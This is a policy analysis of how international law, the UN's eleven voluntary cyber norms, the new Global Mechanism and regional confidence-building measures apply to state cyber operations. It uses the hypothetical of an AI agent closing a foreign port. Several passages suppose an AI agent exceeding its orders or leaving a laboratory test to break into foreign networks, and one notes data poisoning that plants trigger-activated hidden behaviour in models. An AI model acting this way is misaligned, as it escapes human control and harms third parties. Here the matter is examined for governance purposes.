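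If A's military instructed the agent only to map the port's network, and the agent shut the port down instead, the closure would still be A's act. A state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions, and it would make little sense to excuse the state because software, rather than a person, exceeded them. A might claim that an unforeseen malfunction put events beyond its control, but international law denies that defence to a state that took on the risk, and a military that sends an unpredictable agent into a foreign network has arguably done that. A has a better argument that the closure was not an unlawful intervention, because intervention requires coercion and it is hard to coerce a state by accident. The closure could still breach B's sovereignty.

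The rule covers civilian bodies too. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so if a model in one of its tests had closed a foreign port, the act would have counted as Britain's. Britain could then have cited its own view of sovereignty to argue that it had broken no rule.

A private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires effective control over the operation in question. In 1999, a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a standard that is easier to prove, overall control of an organised armed group. Ordinary regulation and government contracts for unrelated work meet neither standard. A company that loses track of an agent it launched for its own test has not acted for its government. The government can still adopt the act as its own later,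 as Iran did when it endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

The nationality of the model doesn't determine which state is responsible either. If Anthropic was right that the group that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations was working for the Chinese state, China is responsible for the few break-ins that succeeded, even though an American company built and ran the model. The United States would have at most a duty to act on what it knew.

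These distinctions determine what B may do about its port. If another state has wronged B, B may take countermeasures, which means breaching one of its own obligations to that state to make it comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. B might suspend a trade concession or disrupt the servers behind the intrusion. But if B targets the wrong state, B itself breaks the law. If a company in A caused the closure by accident and A's officials did what they reasonably could, B cannot take countermeasures because no state has broken the law. It could plead necessity, a narrow excuse for acts that protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, or it could sue the company.

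### Why the cybercrime treaties do not fill the gap

Two treaties deal specifically with computers. The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001, and about 80 states have since become parties, including the United States but not Russia or China. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Russia, which first proposed the convention, told the July 2026 session that 78 countries had signed it. Signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the convention, which takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it.

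Both treaties require each party to criminalize certain acts, including breaking into computers and sabotaging them. The parties also agree to preserve and share electronic evidence, and to extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them at home. But neither treaty forbids a government from sending its own operators into a foreign network.

B could use such a treaty if a criminal gang had closed its port. A gang did much the same to the Japanese port of Nagoya for about two days in July 2023. If A's military did it, B would be asking A to investigate its own officers, and A could refuse on grounds of security or sovereignty, which both treaties allow. If an agent acted without orders, the treaties may not help either, because the offences require intent. Engineers who never meant their agent to leave the test may have committed no crime, and B could be unable to hold any state or person responsible.

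Iran told the July session that the Hanoi convention shows existing law is not enough, because otherwise nobody would have needed to negotiate a new treaty on cybercrime. The convention is weak support for that conclusion. States needed common definitions of crimes because criminal law is national and differs between countries, whereas the Charter already binds all of them. Kiribati, which has about 120,000 people, complained instead that three years of talks had taken up nearly all of its delegation's capacity and that its networks "were not one day better defended" at the end.

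### The dispute over a new treaty

Russia has raised information security at the UN since 1998 and wants the cybercrime convention to be the first of several such treaties. In July 2026 it asked for a treaty to prevent and peacefully settle conflicts between states, based on a draft concept it had already submitted to the UN. The treaty would turn the voluntary norms into law. Russia also wants governments that accuse others of cyberattacks to have to produce evidence. China called the Russian proposal a very good basis for discussion, and Iran noted it as a possible contribution. Cuba and Venezuela also called for binding rules. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that took part in the forum's preparatory talks, adds that new obligations could help keep supply chains intact and prevent malicious software from spreading.

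The port example supports part of this case. Governments disagree about whether closing a port for two days is lawful even though they all accept the Charter, and a victim needs to know whether the closure is lawful before it responds. Cuba also has reason to say that voluntary norms let states avoid legal responsibility. But turning the norms into law would not settle the matter by itself. The norm on critical infrastructure condemns activity that impairs its operation only if the activity already breaks international law, so states would still have to resolve their dispute over sovereignty. In its July speech, Russia did not say where a treaty should set the threshold.

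Opponents mostly answer that the law is sufficient and that states should work out how to apply it. South Korea and Israel see no need for a new treaty, and Ukraine does not support one. Ireland said, more cautiously, that there may be gaps in how states understand the law, but that at this stage it does not see significant gaps in the law itself. That distinction does little to help B, because if governments still disagree after more than a decade about whether sovereignty is a rule, the gap in understanding has much the same effect as a gap in the law. Opponents also have their own interests. Britain told the same session that states have the right to use cyber capabilities within the law, and a vague law leaves more room to use them. In 2025 the United States refused even a separate UN working group on international law, because it expected some states to use the discussions to push for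 binding obligations.

The objection about control of information is stronger. Western governments usually want rules about damage to computers and networks. Russia speaks of information security, which can also cover what people read and write. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that the threats Russia listed in July included satellite internet, which Russia accused unnamed states of using to interfere in other countries by inciting protests. A treaty based on that idea could give governments a legal argument for cutting their citizens off from foreign news. A narrower text could leave content out, but opponents doubt that Russia would accept one. They also doubt, for technical reasons, that anyone could check compliance.

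Some states also question Russia's good faith in calling for a new treaty. France told the July session that the most fervent defenders of a treaty were trampling on existing law, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in mind. The dispute resumed in October 2026 in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, when Russia proposed a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. According to the Senegalese news site PressAfrik, France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it defends in the committee. Ukraine said that Russia, unable to control the UN forum from inside, was trying to do so from outside. Australia backed the critics, and Iran took a milder line. Russia dismissed the accusations and described its wording as neutral and faithful to earlier UN work. Bad faith would be a reason to distrust Russia's promises, but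 a treaty would bind Russia too, and critics would still have to explain why the rules themselves are bad.

Many smaller states fall between these camps. Kiribati does not oppose a treaty, but it first wants help understanding and applying existing law, which is a reasonable order for a delegation of three people. The Pacific Islands Forum gave similar advice. Brazil sees no contradiction between applying existing rules now and adding specific ones later if needed.

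Russia can win votes on texts that Western states oppose. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that in November 2026 another Assembly committee adopted Russia's resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. That text left out military uses, so the vote is weak evidence of support for limits on cyber operations. The cybercrime convention is a closer precedent. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on it, over Western objections, and many of the governments that had voted no later negotiated and signed the convention. But that treaty asked governments to restrain criminals, not themselves. A majority could open talks on a treaty that limits states, but it could not make the states with the strongest cyber forces join.

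Academic advocates of a convention take a different approach from Russia. They would ban states from using cyber weapons with intent to kill or injure people or seriously disrupt another state's vital systems, but would leave out espionage and ordinary crime, which avoids most of the dispute over content. They argue that having a clear line matters more than exactly where it falls, because states could then tell a violation from a mistake and threaten a credible response. In their view, a treaty would therefore strengthen deterrence and need not replace it. It would have to offer states enough benefit to join, set rules they can follow with current technology, produce credible information about what others are doing, and impose consequences for violations. They add that defence in cyberspace is stronger than most planners believe, so states would give up less by agreeing to limits.

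Critics' first objection is that cyber weapons are hard to define. An accountant and an attacker can use the same laptop, so a treaty can't ban the tool as it might ban a missile. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* summarises a literature review and expert interviews by Helene Pleil and colleagues in Germany, who conclude that negotiators should ban certain actions instead. Advocates propose something similar. The two sides disagree about enforcement, because Pleil's experts see no chance of verification and little political will among governments that are still discovering how useful cyber tools are.

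A ban on actions would cover the port case if A's military had sent the agent on purpose and negotiators counted a two-day closure as serious disruption. It would not cover an agent that closed the port without orders, because the definition depends on what a state intended. The ban's advocates wrote before AI agents could run intrusions, and they assumed that private groups could seldom mount a sophisticated attack without government backing. That assumption looks weaker now that anyone can download ARTEX. A convention written today would also need to oblige states to supervise the companies and laboratories that run such agents. States that doubt they owe any duty over what happens on their territory would have to agree to this.

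## The UN's voluntary norms and the permanent forum for them

Governments cannot agree on a cyber treaty, but they have a list of eleven voluntary norms. Experts from twenty states wrote the norms at the United Nations in 2015, and the General Assembly called on every member state to follow them. Diplomats refer to the norms by letter, from A to K. Since March 2026, states have also had a permanent forum for discussing them, the Global Mechanism.

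### How rivals agreed on eleven norms

The General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998. From 2004 it set up six small groups of governmental experts, and later two working groups open to all member states. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) reports that four of the six expert groups and both working groups reached consensus.

The group that wrote the norms included the United States, Russia, China, Britain, Israel and Ghana. The norms reflected proposals from rival camps. The United States had campaigned for promises not to damage critical infrastructure or attack emergency response teams. Russia and China had asked for a pledge on supply chains in a draft code of conduct they sent to the General Assembly in 2011.

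The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, mainly because its members disagreed about how international law applies. The Assembly then ran two processes in parallel, an expert group backed by the United States and an open working group backed by Russia. Both reached consensus in 2021. The experts added guidance on how to carry out each norm, and the working group reaffirmed the existing norms. Cuba told the July 2026 session that the norms still lack universal acceptance because not every state sat in the groups that drafted them. That complaint was fair in 2015, but Cuba could join both open working groups, which confirmed the norms by consensus.

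| Norm | What states should do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperate to make ICTs more secure and prevent harmful practices | Cooperation |
| B | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is | Restraint |
| C | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Restraint |
| D | Share information and help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists | Cooperation |
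| E | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Restraint |
| F | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public, in breach of international law | Restraint |
| G | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Protection |
| H | Respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Cooperation |
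| I | Keep supply chains trustworthy and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | Protection |
| J | Encourage people to report vulnerabilities, and share remedies | Protection |
| K | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack | Restraint |

None of the eleven norms mentions AI. Brazil told the July session that the norms have lasted because they describe actions rather than technologies. That approach works as long as a person decides on the action. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* warns that AI brings forms of autonomy that strain norms written for conduct under human direction.

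The second working group, which finished in July 2025, did not deal with that problem and left the list of norms unchanged. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, states noted in the group's final report that AI and quantum computing expand opportunities for development, and that AI systems and their training data need to be safe and secure. This is sensible advice about protecting AI, but it gives a government no guidance on how to control an AI agent that it sends into a foreign network.

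### How four of the norms cope with AI

Norm F matters most in a conflict between rivals because it covers the power grids, hospitals and ports that an attacker would want to shut down. Each government decides which of its own systems are critical, so an attacker may not know that a target is off limits. Vanuatu told the July session that disaster warning networks should count, and Kiribati said it was identifying its critical infrastructure for the first time.

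Norm F also covers damaging or disrupting critical infrastructure, but not breaking into its networks. A group that waits inside a power company's network, as the US government says Volt Typhoon did, can comply with the norm's wording for years. AI widens this gap. If it lets one team break into many more networks than before, the team's government could hold access to much of a rival's infrastructure and truthfully say that it had damaged none of it.

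Norm F does not cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network during a laboratory test, because no government intended the damage. Norm H is more useful to the victim. Under its second half, states should respond to requests to stop malicious activity that comes from their territory and threatens another country's critical infrastructure. The victim does not have to prove that the government ordered the activity. But the government could reply that an agent trying to pass a test is not malicious, and the agent may finish before the two governments have exchanged messages. States could solve the first problem by agreeing that intent does not matter when one state asks another to stop an intrusion.

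Norm K protects emergency response teams, the specialists who trace intrusions, warn other organisations and get systems running again. States should not attack these teams or use them to attack others. The norm depends on keeping the teams separate from a state's own hackers, which some governments do not do. Britain's and Canada's national cyber centres, for example, belong to signals intelligence agencies that also run offensive operations. Costa Rica told the July session that states should recognise response teams as trusted technical bodies, distinct from offensive intelligence work.

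Norm K holds up fairly well where a state gives an AI agent its orders, because the operators can tell the agent to leave response teams alone. But the agent still has to recognise the teams' machines, and publishing a list of them would also help attackers. The norm also says that states should not use response teams for attacks, which is harder to uphold. A team that uses an agent to trace an intruder may find that the agent has entered a foreign server, which the server's owner would see as an attack.

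Norm I covers supply chains, through which an intruder can reach thousands of organisations at once. In December 2020 the American security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered that intruders had hidden code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied it. Norm I is weaker than a ban, since states need only take reasonable steps to keep products trustworthy and "seek to prevent" harmful hidden functions.

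An AI model also has a supply chain. Switzerland told the July session that it worries about data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model. A buyer can inspect a program's code for a hidden function, but hidden behavior in a model may appear only when a particular input triggers it. Norm I applies to such tampering in principle, but the buyer may have no reliable way to detect it.

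Under norm I, states should also try to stop the spread of malicious tools, but on this point the norm barely works. Once somebody had published ARTEX for free, no government could withdraw it from circulation. Defenders also need tools that find weaknesses, so a state that suppressed all such tools would make its own networks less secure.

Norm J, on reporting vulnerabilities, has the same problem. States should encourage people to report flaws responsibly, but the norm does not oblige a government to disclose the flaws its own spies find. The United States published rules in 2017 for deciding whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for the government's own use. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that this helps Chinese state hackers stockpile flaws.

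AI can increase both the number of flaws that need repair and the number that governments keep secret. If researchers find a few flaws a month, the maker can usually repair them before the details get out. If AI finds hundreds in a week, the maker can't repair them as fast as they are reported, and a list of unrepaired flaws is what an attacker wants. A government that keeps one flaw in ten for its own use will also keep far more of them. Italy asked in July for coordinated procedures and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, which would bring in more reports. To keep norm J useful, states would also have to help with repairs, especially of free software that volunteers maintain, and say how many flaws they may hold back.

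### The norms and the record

Stuxnet predated the norms, so it could not have violated them. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and spread to tens of thousands of other computers. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has acknowledged this, and no Western state has penalised either. After a similar attack today, Iran could declare the plant critical infrastructure, and the attackers would have to argue that the operation was lawful, perhaps as self-defence.

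On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. A year later, another attack left part of Kyiv without power for about an hour. In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on a unit of Russian military intelligence for both attacks, and in October the United States charged six of the agency's officers. Russia denied involvement. If Russia was responsible, it is hard to think of a clearer breach of norm F, but nearly five years passed after the first attack before anyone faced sanctions or charges for it.

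The NotPetya attack of June 2017 involved several norms. The attackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk. An American estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. The code used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had issued a patch by then, but many users had not installed it. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. Moscow denied responsibility, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. Russia may never have intended to hit Maersk, and norm F covers only intentional damage. States would face the same difficulty with an AI agent that went beyond its target.

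About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany could no longer monitor them remotely. The EU, Britain, the United States and other allies blamed Russia that May. The EU said the attack went against what all UN members, including Russia, expected of one another. By then Western governments had imposed so many sanctions over the invasion itself that any extra penalty for the Viasat attack is hard to identify.

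China made its own accusations in 2025. In April, police in Harbin offered a reward for three people they named as NSA agents, whom they accused of attacks on the Asian Winter Games held in the city that February. In October, China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones at the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and had then broken into the center itself. Washington confirmed neither charge. Chinese agencies published technical details, but outsiders cannot check them against the original systems, and Beijing gathered no coalition to impose sanctions. Even if China's account of the time center intrusion is accurate, the intrusion may not have broken norm F, because China says it stopped the intrusion before it did serious damage. Washington's accusations over Volt Typhoon face the same difficulty in showing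 a breach of the norm.

### Whether broken norms are worth having

Cuba told the July session that voluntary norms depend on political will, that attacks increase every year, and that the norms are therefore only a step towards binding rules. ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* also calls the lack of a real means of enforcement a basic vulnerability. Ukraine answered that Russia breaks the UN Charter, which is binding, so making the norms law would not make Russia obey them. Ukraine has a point, although a binding rule would give victims legal remedies that they now lack.

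Defenders of the norms argue that they give states a standard by which to judge one another. The Netherlands said in July that the norms create mutual expectations even though they do not bind, and Switzerland said that they let the international community assess what states do. Sanctions do not legally depend on the norms, although some defenders credit the norms with making them possible. President Obama created the American legal basis for cyber sanctions in April 2015, about three months before the experts finished their report, and the EU's sanctions rest on its own law. The norms add a reason for acting that other governments can share. The governments that condemned the Viasat attack, for example, could point to a standard that Russia's own expert had approved.

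The EU described to the July session how it would use norm B in such a case. Its agencies and 27 member states pool what they know before deciding whether to name a culprit or respond in some other way. The response should be proportionate to the scale, duration and impact of the attack. This process gives some protection against the hasty accusations that make a crisis worse, but it takes time, and shared AI tools will make it take longer.

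There is less evidence that censure changes what governments do. The sanctions of 2018 and 2020 did not prevent the Viasat attack. Nobody can count the attacks that leaders considered and dropped, so the norms may have had an unrecorded effect. But a government that has decided to invade its neighbour is unlikely to call off a cyberattack because other states might jointly condemn it. If the norms restrain anyone, it is more likely to be a government that still wants good relations with those states.

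Accusers also apply the norms selectively. Western states jointly condemn Russia and China but not one another, which lets their rivals portray the norms as a Western instrument. Yet those rivals use the norms too. When Ukraine accused Russia in July of breaking norms C and F, Russia replied that no country had violated the framework more brazenly than Ukraine, which it accused of sheltering hackers and fraudsters. Iran said that American and Israeli cyber operations against it had hit critical infrastructure and essential civilian services, and Israel dismissed its claims. These states apply the norms mostly to their enemies, but they treat them as a standard that other delegations will recognise, which Cuba's argument overlooks. Without the norms, an accuser would have to persuade others that the conduct was wrong as well as that it happened.

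### The Global Mechanism

The two working groups had fixed terms, and delegates spent much of that time arguing about what should come next. Many governments, France and Egypt among the first, wanted a programme for carrying out the norms, with smaller groups for particular problems. Russia wanted a permanent working group in which all states met in plenary. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces how support for the rival models converged on a single forum that decides by consensus. States accepted thematic groups as part of it in July 2024, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. They adopted the full plan on 11 July 2025 in the final report, which CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* summarises.

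The forum covers five subjects: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building, which means help for states that lack money or specialists. All member states meet in plenary once a year, and two thematic groups meet separately. Every five years, starting in 2030, a review conference decides how the forum should work from then on. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs the forum for its first two years.

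Because the plenary decides by consensus, any state can block a decision, which EU Cyber Direct calls a de facto veto. States had the same power in the old working groups, but those groups had a closing date, and delegates compromised in the last days to avoid going home with nothing. A permanent forum has no such deadline. However, its members no longer have to negotiate over whether it will survive, and they can take up a new technology without waiting for a new mandate. EU Cyber Direct hopes that regular reviews will create some urgency, but concedes that a conference four years away may not create as much as a session about to end.

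Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that delegates at the first session, in March 2026, could not agree on the agenda for July or on who should choose the co-facilitators, the diplomats who steer the thematic groups. Russia, China, Iran and a few others wanted all states to approve the names by consensus, while a broad coalition wanted López to appoint them after consultation. She went ahead and named Australia and Egypt for one group and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the other. Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected to the method in July, but by then states had agreed on the agendas for 2026 and 2027.

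### What the July plenary did about AI and norms

AI came up throughout the July debate on threats. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that its staff prepared with AI tools and then checked, records that speakers described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities, speeds up operations and helps less skilled attackers. The International Committee of the Red Cross also raised the risk of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. The plenary agreed on no measures to address these risks. López listed AI among the common themes in her oral summary and left the details to the thematic groups.

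Some delegations also asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate other UN talks on AI. López co-chairs one of these, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue covers only civilian uses of AI, so if the Global Mechanism leaves AI to the Dialogue, neither will deal with an AI agent that a military sends into a rival's network.

China made the most specific request for new norms. It put AI first and asked for safeguards on the most advanced models. It also wanted states to promise not to damage one another's critical infrastructure or steal important data from it. The promise on data theft would close a gap in norm F that matters to Beijing after the intrusion it alleges at its time centre. It would also forbid what Washington accuses Salt Typhoon of doing to American telecommunications companies, so each side would have to give up a kind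 of spying it accuses the other of.

Morocco also wanted to keep the list open to change because of AI. Iran asked López to compile every proposal for a new norm into one draft, and wanted states to discuss it alongside the existing norms. Most speakers preferred to carry out the eleven norms first. Vanuatu called for "observance, not expansion", and Tonga said that every hour spent on new wording took time away from helping states apply the existing norms. Brazil thought states could do both, provided there was consensus. The UN transcript contains no American statement on the subject.

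In her summary, López noted the broad support for implementation and added that some delegations were open to further norms. States had reached a similar position a year earlier. Their July 2025 report kept the idea of additional norms but left it out of the recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. China cannot get its proposals adopted as long as Israel sees no need for new norms and South Korea wants none at this stage.

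Supporters of implementation want to start with a voluntary checklist of practical steps for each norm. States had hoped to adopt it with the 2025 report but dropped it, probably as part of a compromise over language on new norms, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Israel now wants to review the checklist and perhaps redraft it, while Iran will discuss it only alongside new norms. Completing the checklist would improve a government's defences against AI-enabled operations, and small states have good reason to want that first. But it would not commit the government to anything specific about how it supervises AI agents.

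### Outside experts and the December meetings

Companies, laboratories and independent researchers hold much of the evidence on what AI agents do, so their access to the forum matters. Under rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a single member state can keep an organisation out of the plenary by objecting. The state need not give a reason. The chair then consults for up to three months and reports back, and only a consensus of all states can overturn the objection.

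In 2026 member states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in the forum. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that Russia objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and security companies. Hakmeh and Kaspar are not neutral, since their own organisations were among the 50, but EU Cyber Direct gives the same totals. They argue that poorer states lose most, because rich governments can call in their own companies and pay for their own research.

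Defenders of the objections reply that states agreed to this procedure by consensus and that it keeps politics out of technical discussions. The first point is true, but the same text encourages states to use objections judiciously, and Russia objected to nearly half of all applicants. Whether the procedure keeps politics out is hard to assess when the objecting states give no reasons. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) calls López's wish to involve non-governmental organisations in the thematic groups debatable, although the association itself spoke at one of her preparatory meetings.

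Blocked organisations can still submit written material, and Italy told the July plenary that it had drawn on contributions from four that Russia had kept out. They may also be able to take part in the thematic groups, where states can nominate experts to give briefings. Canada and others say that states agreed in 2025 to let outsiders take part throughout these discussions, but Russia says that member states must agree to each briefing. The outcome of this dispute will largely determine whether people who build or test AI agents can explain them to the diplomats.

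UNODA lists the first meetings of the two thematic groups for 7–11 December 2026, so neither had produced any results by the start of that month. The first group will discuss emerging threats and how new technology, which clearly includes AI, affects critical infrastructure. The second will discuss the basic skills and institutions that states need to protect that infrastructure. After expert briefings, delegates are to discuss specific problems and may draft recommendations, which only the plenary can adopt. Brazil warned in March that the groups could become talking shops without a set way to pass on their work, and López was still consulting on how they should do so when the July session ended.

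Japan wants the first group to work out what due diligence requires of states, and Vanuatu has asked what it would mean for countries with different resources. That discussion is the most direct way to bring AI agents under the existing norms. States could agree, for instance, that when a government learns that a company's agent has entered foreign systems, it should have the company stop the agent, warn the victim and preserve the records. They would need only a shared reading of norms C and H, not a new norm.

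## Contact points, consultations and transparency between states

The Global Mechanism inherited eight confidence-building measures (CBMs), along with the eleven norms, from the working group that preceded it. Regional organisations in Europe, Asia, the Americas and West Africa have their own lists. States adopted all of these measures to reduce misunderstandings, and none limits what a state may do in a rival's networks. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Pleil (2025) used documents and expert interviews to compare how six organisations carry out their measures. She recorded what states do, but did not try to measure whether it prevents conflict.

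### Four kinds of measure

Cyber CBMs help states communicate, publish information about themselves, consult each other after an incident, or practise these things together. Contact points and hotlines support communication. They matter because the engineers who can disconnect a server usually work in a different office from the diplomats who can speak for their government, and the diplomats may not understand the technical evidence. Most directories therefore list both a technical point of contact (POC), often in an emergency response team, and a diplomatic one in the foreign ministry.

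Under transparency measures, states are asked to publish their cyber strategies, explain what each agency does, and set out how they think international law applies. An online portal run by UNIDIR held more than 1,500 policy documents by the end of 2023. A rival can learn from these documents how a government organises its cyber agencies and when it would claim a right to self-defence, but much less about what its forces can do. By 2011, as Borghard and Lonergan recount, states were exchanging the locations, staffing and equipment of their military units every year under the successors to the Helsinki Final Act, but no cyber measure calls for a comparable exchange.

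In a consultation, the victim state asks another government to explain an incident. It may want that government to stop the activity, or only to say what it knows. Asking privately lets the victim avoid making a public accusation that it might be unable to prove, or could prove only by revealing how it monitors its networks.

Joint exercises are mostly tabletop games in which officials work through a fictional incident. They test whether the phone numbers work and whether each state's own engineers and diplomats can agree on a response in time.

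### A query through the UN directory

The UN's global POC directory is open to every member state, including those that belong to no regional network. Suppose an AI agent has just closed the container port in State B, as in the earlier example, and B's engineers trace the agent to a server in State A. B's technical contact logs in to the directory, a website that UNODA maintains, and looks up A's contacts. The website does not carry messages, so she telephones or emails her counterpart. She gives her name and office, describes the incident in as much detail as she can, and asks what A knows. She also says how urgent the matter is, proposes a channel for further messages, and names the agency in B that will handle the case.

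A's contact can answer at once, or promise to look into the matter and estimate when he will reply. The two then agree on a channel. They should keep what they exchange confidential unless both consent to sharing it, and keep a record where possible. The UN secretariat has drafted a form for such queries, but Pleil reports that states were still discussing it in late 2025, so B has to decide for itself what to tell A.

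The directory is voluntary, and the agreed procedure has no step for when nobody answers. It sets no deadline and gives B no higher official to contact. B could call A's embassy or accuse A in public, as it could have done without the directory.

A state that gets no reply from a rival's contact in the UN's global directory of cyber contact points could misread the silence. The contact may be hiding something or may have changed jobs. Twice a year, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sends every registered contact a test message and asks for confirmation within 48 hours. In the tests of June and December 2024, only 60 to 70 per cent replied. The directory covered 92 states when it opened in May 2024 and about 120 by mid-2025, which left more than 70 of the UN's 193 members without a listed contact. In March 2025, officials held a first online exercise to practise using the directory across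 time zones.

Some governments have complained of too many messages. In December 2024 France asked other states not to exploit or overuse the directory. Two months later France and Germany issued a joint statement about identical requests that kept arriving after the recipients had explained how to seek a remedy. The two governments said the requests seemed aimed at "spamming our cybersecurity agencies". Pleil does not name the sender, who may have thought the earlier answers inadequate. The procedure does not limit how often a state may ask about the same incident, so a hostile government can waste a rival's time without breaking any rule.

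The Global Mechanism's plenary discussed CBMs and the directory on 22 and 23 July 2026. According to UNIDIR, states reported in the debate on threats earlier that week that the lines between government operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were blurring, and that governments used proxies so they could deny involvement. This makes the answer to a query harder to interpret, because A's contact may truthfully say that none of A's agencies closed the port but not know whether a contractor did.

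### The OSCE's sixteen measures

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It had managed CBMs for armies since the Cold War, and in 2013 it became the first multilateral organisation to adopt them for cyber operations. It adopted eleven measures that year and five more in 2016. Pleil calls a measure widely implemented if a large majority of states carry it out or take part in activities meant to implement it.

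| No. | What states should do | Pleil's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share their views of ICT threats | Implemented, but not widely |
| 2 | Have their national cyber bodies cooperate | Too little data |
| 3 | Consult to reduce misperception and tension | Widely implemented |
| 4 | Report on steps to keep the internet open and secure | Implemented, but not widely |
| 5 | Use the OSCE to exchange good practice | Widely implemented |
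| 6 | Have laws that allow cooperation against criminals and terrorists | Widely implemented |
| 7 | Share their strategies, policies and organisation | Widely implemented |
| 8 | Name contact points and keep them current | Widely implemented |
| 9 | List and explain the terms they use | Widely implemented as a list; common definitions dropped |
| 10 | Exchange views over OSCE channels | Widely implemented |
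| 11 | Send experts to at least three meetings a year | Widely implemented |
| 12 | Hold regional workshops and exchanges | Implemented, but not widely |
| 13 | Train officials to use protected channels | Widely implemented |
| 14 | Promote partnerships with companies | Widely implemented, often implicitly |
| 15 | Cooperate on critical infrastructure and classify incidents | Widely implemented, often implicitly |
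| 16 | Encourage reporting of vulnerabilities | Implemented, but not widely |

Four of the measures work together in a crisis. A government finds the right official in the list of contacts (measure 8), writes over the OSCE's secure computer network (10) using a standard form (13), and asks for consultations (3) if it needs more than a written reply. States have agreed on nine forms for purposes such as reporting an incident, requesting information and expressing concern. Twice a year the OSCE's staff test the contacts, giving them 24 hours to confirm their details or 48 hours to respond to an invented incident. The response has generally been good. All but one of the states have named a contact, compared with about 60 per cent in 2015.

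A high rating does not show that a measure has prevented anything. Germany and Switzerland led work on a consultation procedure, and states practised it in 2024 and 2025, but nobody has yet used it in a real incident. Measure 6 scores well largely because most OSCE states have joined the Budapest convention on cybercrime, which took effect nine years before the measure existed. Pleil calls this kind of practice implicit because states follow it for their own reasons, and she warns that counting all of it would exaggerate what CBMs have achieved.

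The work on the OSCE's measure 9 shows that states can be transparent about their terminology without agreeing on definitions. In a project led by Serbia, students searched 225 documents for the terms that governments use, and the resulting glossary has more than 2,000 entries. The OSCE originally planned to produce common definitions later, but its members have given that up because the choice of terms often reflects a political position. Even the OSCE's own phrase, "cyber/ICT security", is a compromise between rival vocabularies.

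### Asia and the Americas

The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum built around the South-East Asian states, includes the United States, China, Russia and both Koreas. China belongs to neither the OSCE nor the Organization of American States (OAS), so the Asian forum is the most relevant of the three to a conflict between the United States and China, though it is also the weakest.

| | OSCE | ASEAN Regional Forum | OAS |
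|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 27 | 35 |
| Measures | 16 | No fixed list; a work plan from 2015 | 11 |
| Contacts | All states but one | 20 participants by 2024 | 84 people by 2025, 22 of them in foreign ministries |
| Time to acknowledge | 24 or 48 hours in tests | Ideally 48 hours for a request to consult | No fixed number of hours |
| Main activity | Crisis communication | Workshops | Training |

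Each activity in the Asian forum needs an ASEAN state and an outside partner as sponsors, and approval from all participants at several levels. Participants have blocked many proposals because of political tensions. Apart from the contact directory, which Malaysia and Australia test from time to time, the forum has produced little more than one or two workshops a year.

The forum has a consultation procedure for attacks on critical infrastructure, which Singapore and the EU drew up in 2018. A victim that suspects another participant sends it a notice that assigns no blame. The other government should acknowledge the notice and say when it will respond. The two then agree on where and when to talk, and may bring in a mediator. If they cannot resolve the case, they can take it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto any action. Pleil found no record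 of anyone using the procedure.

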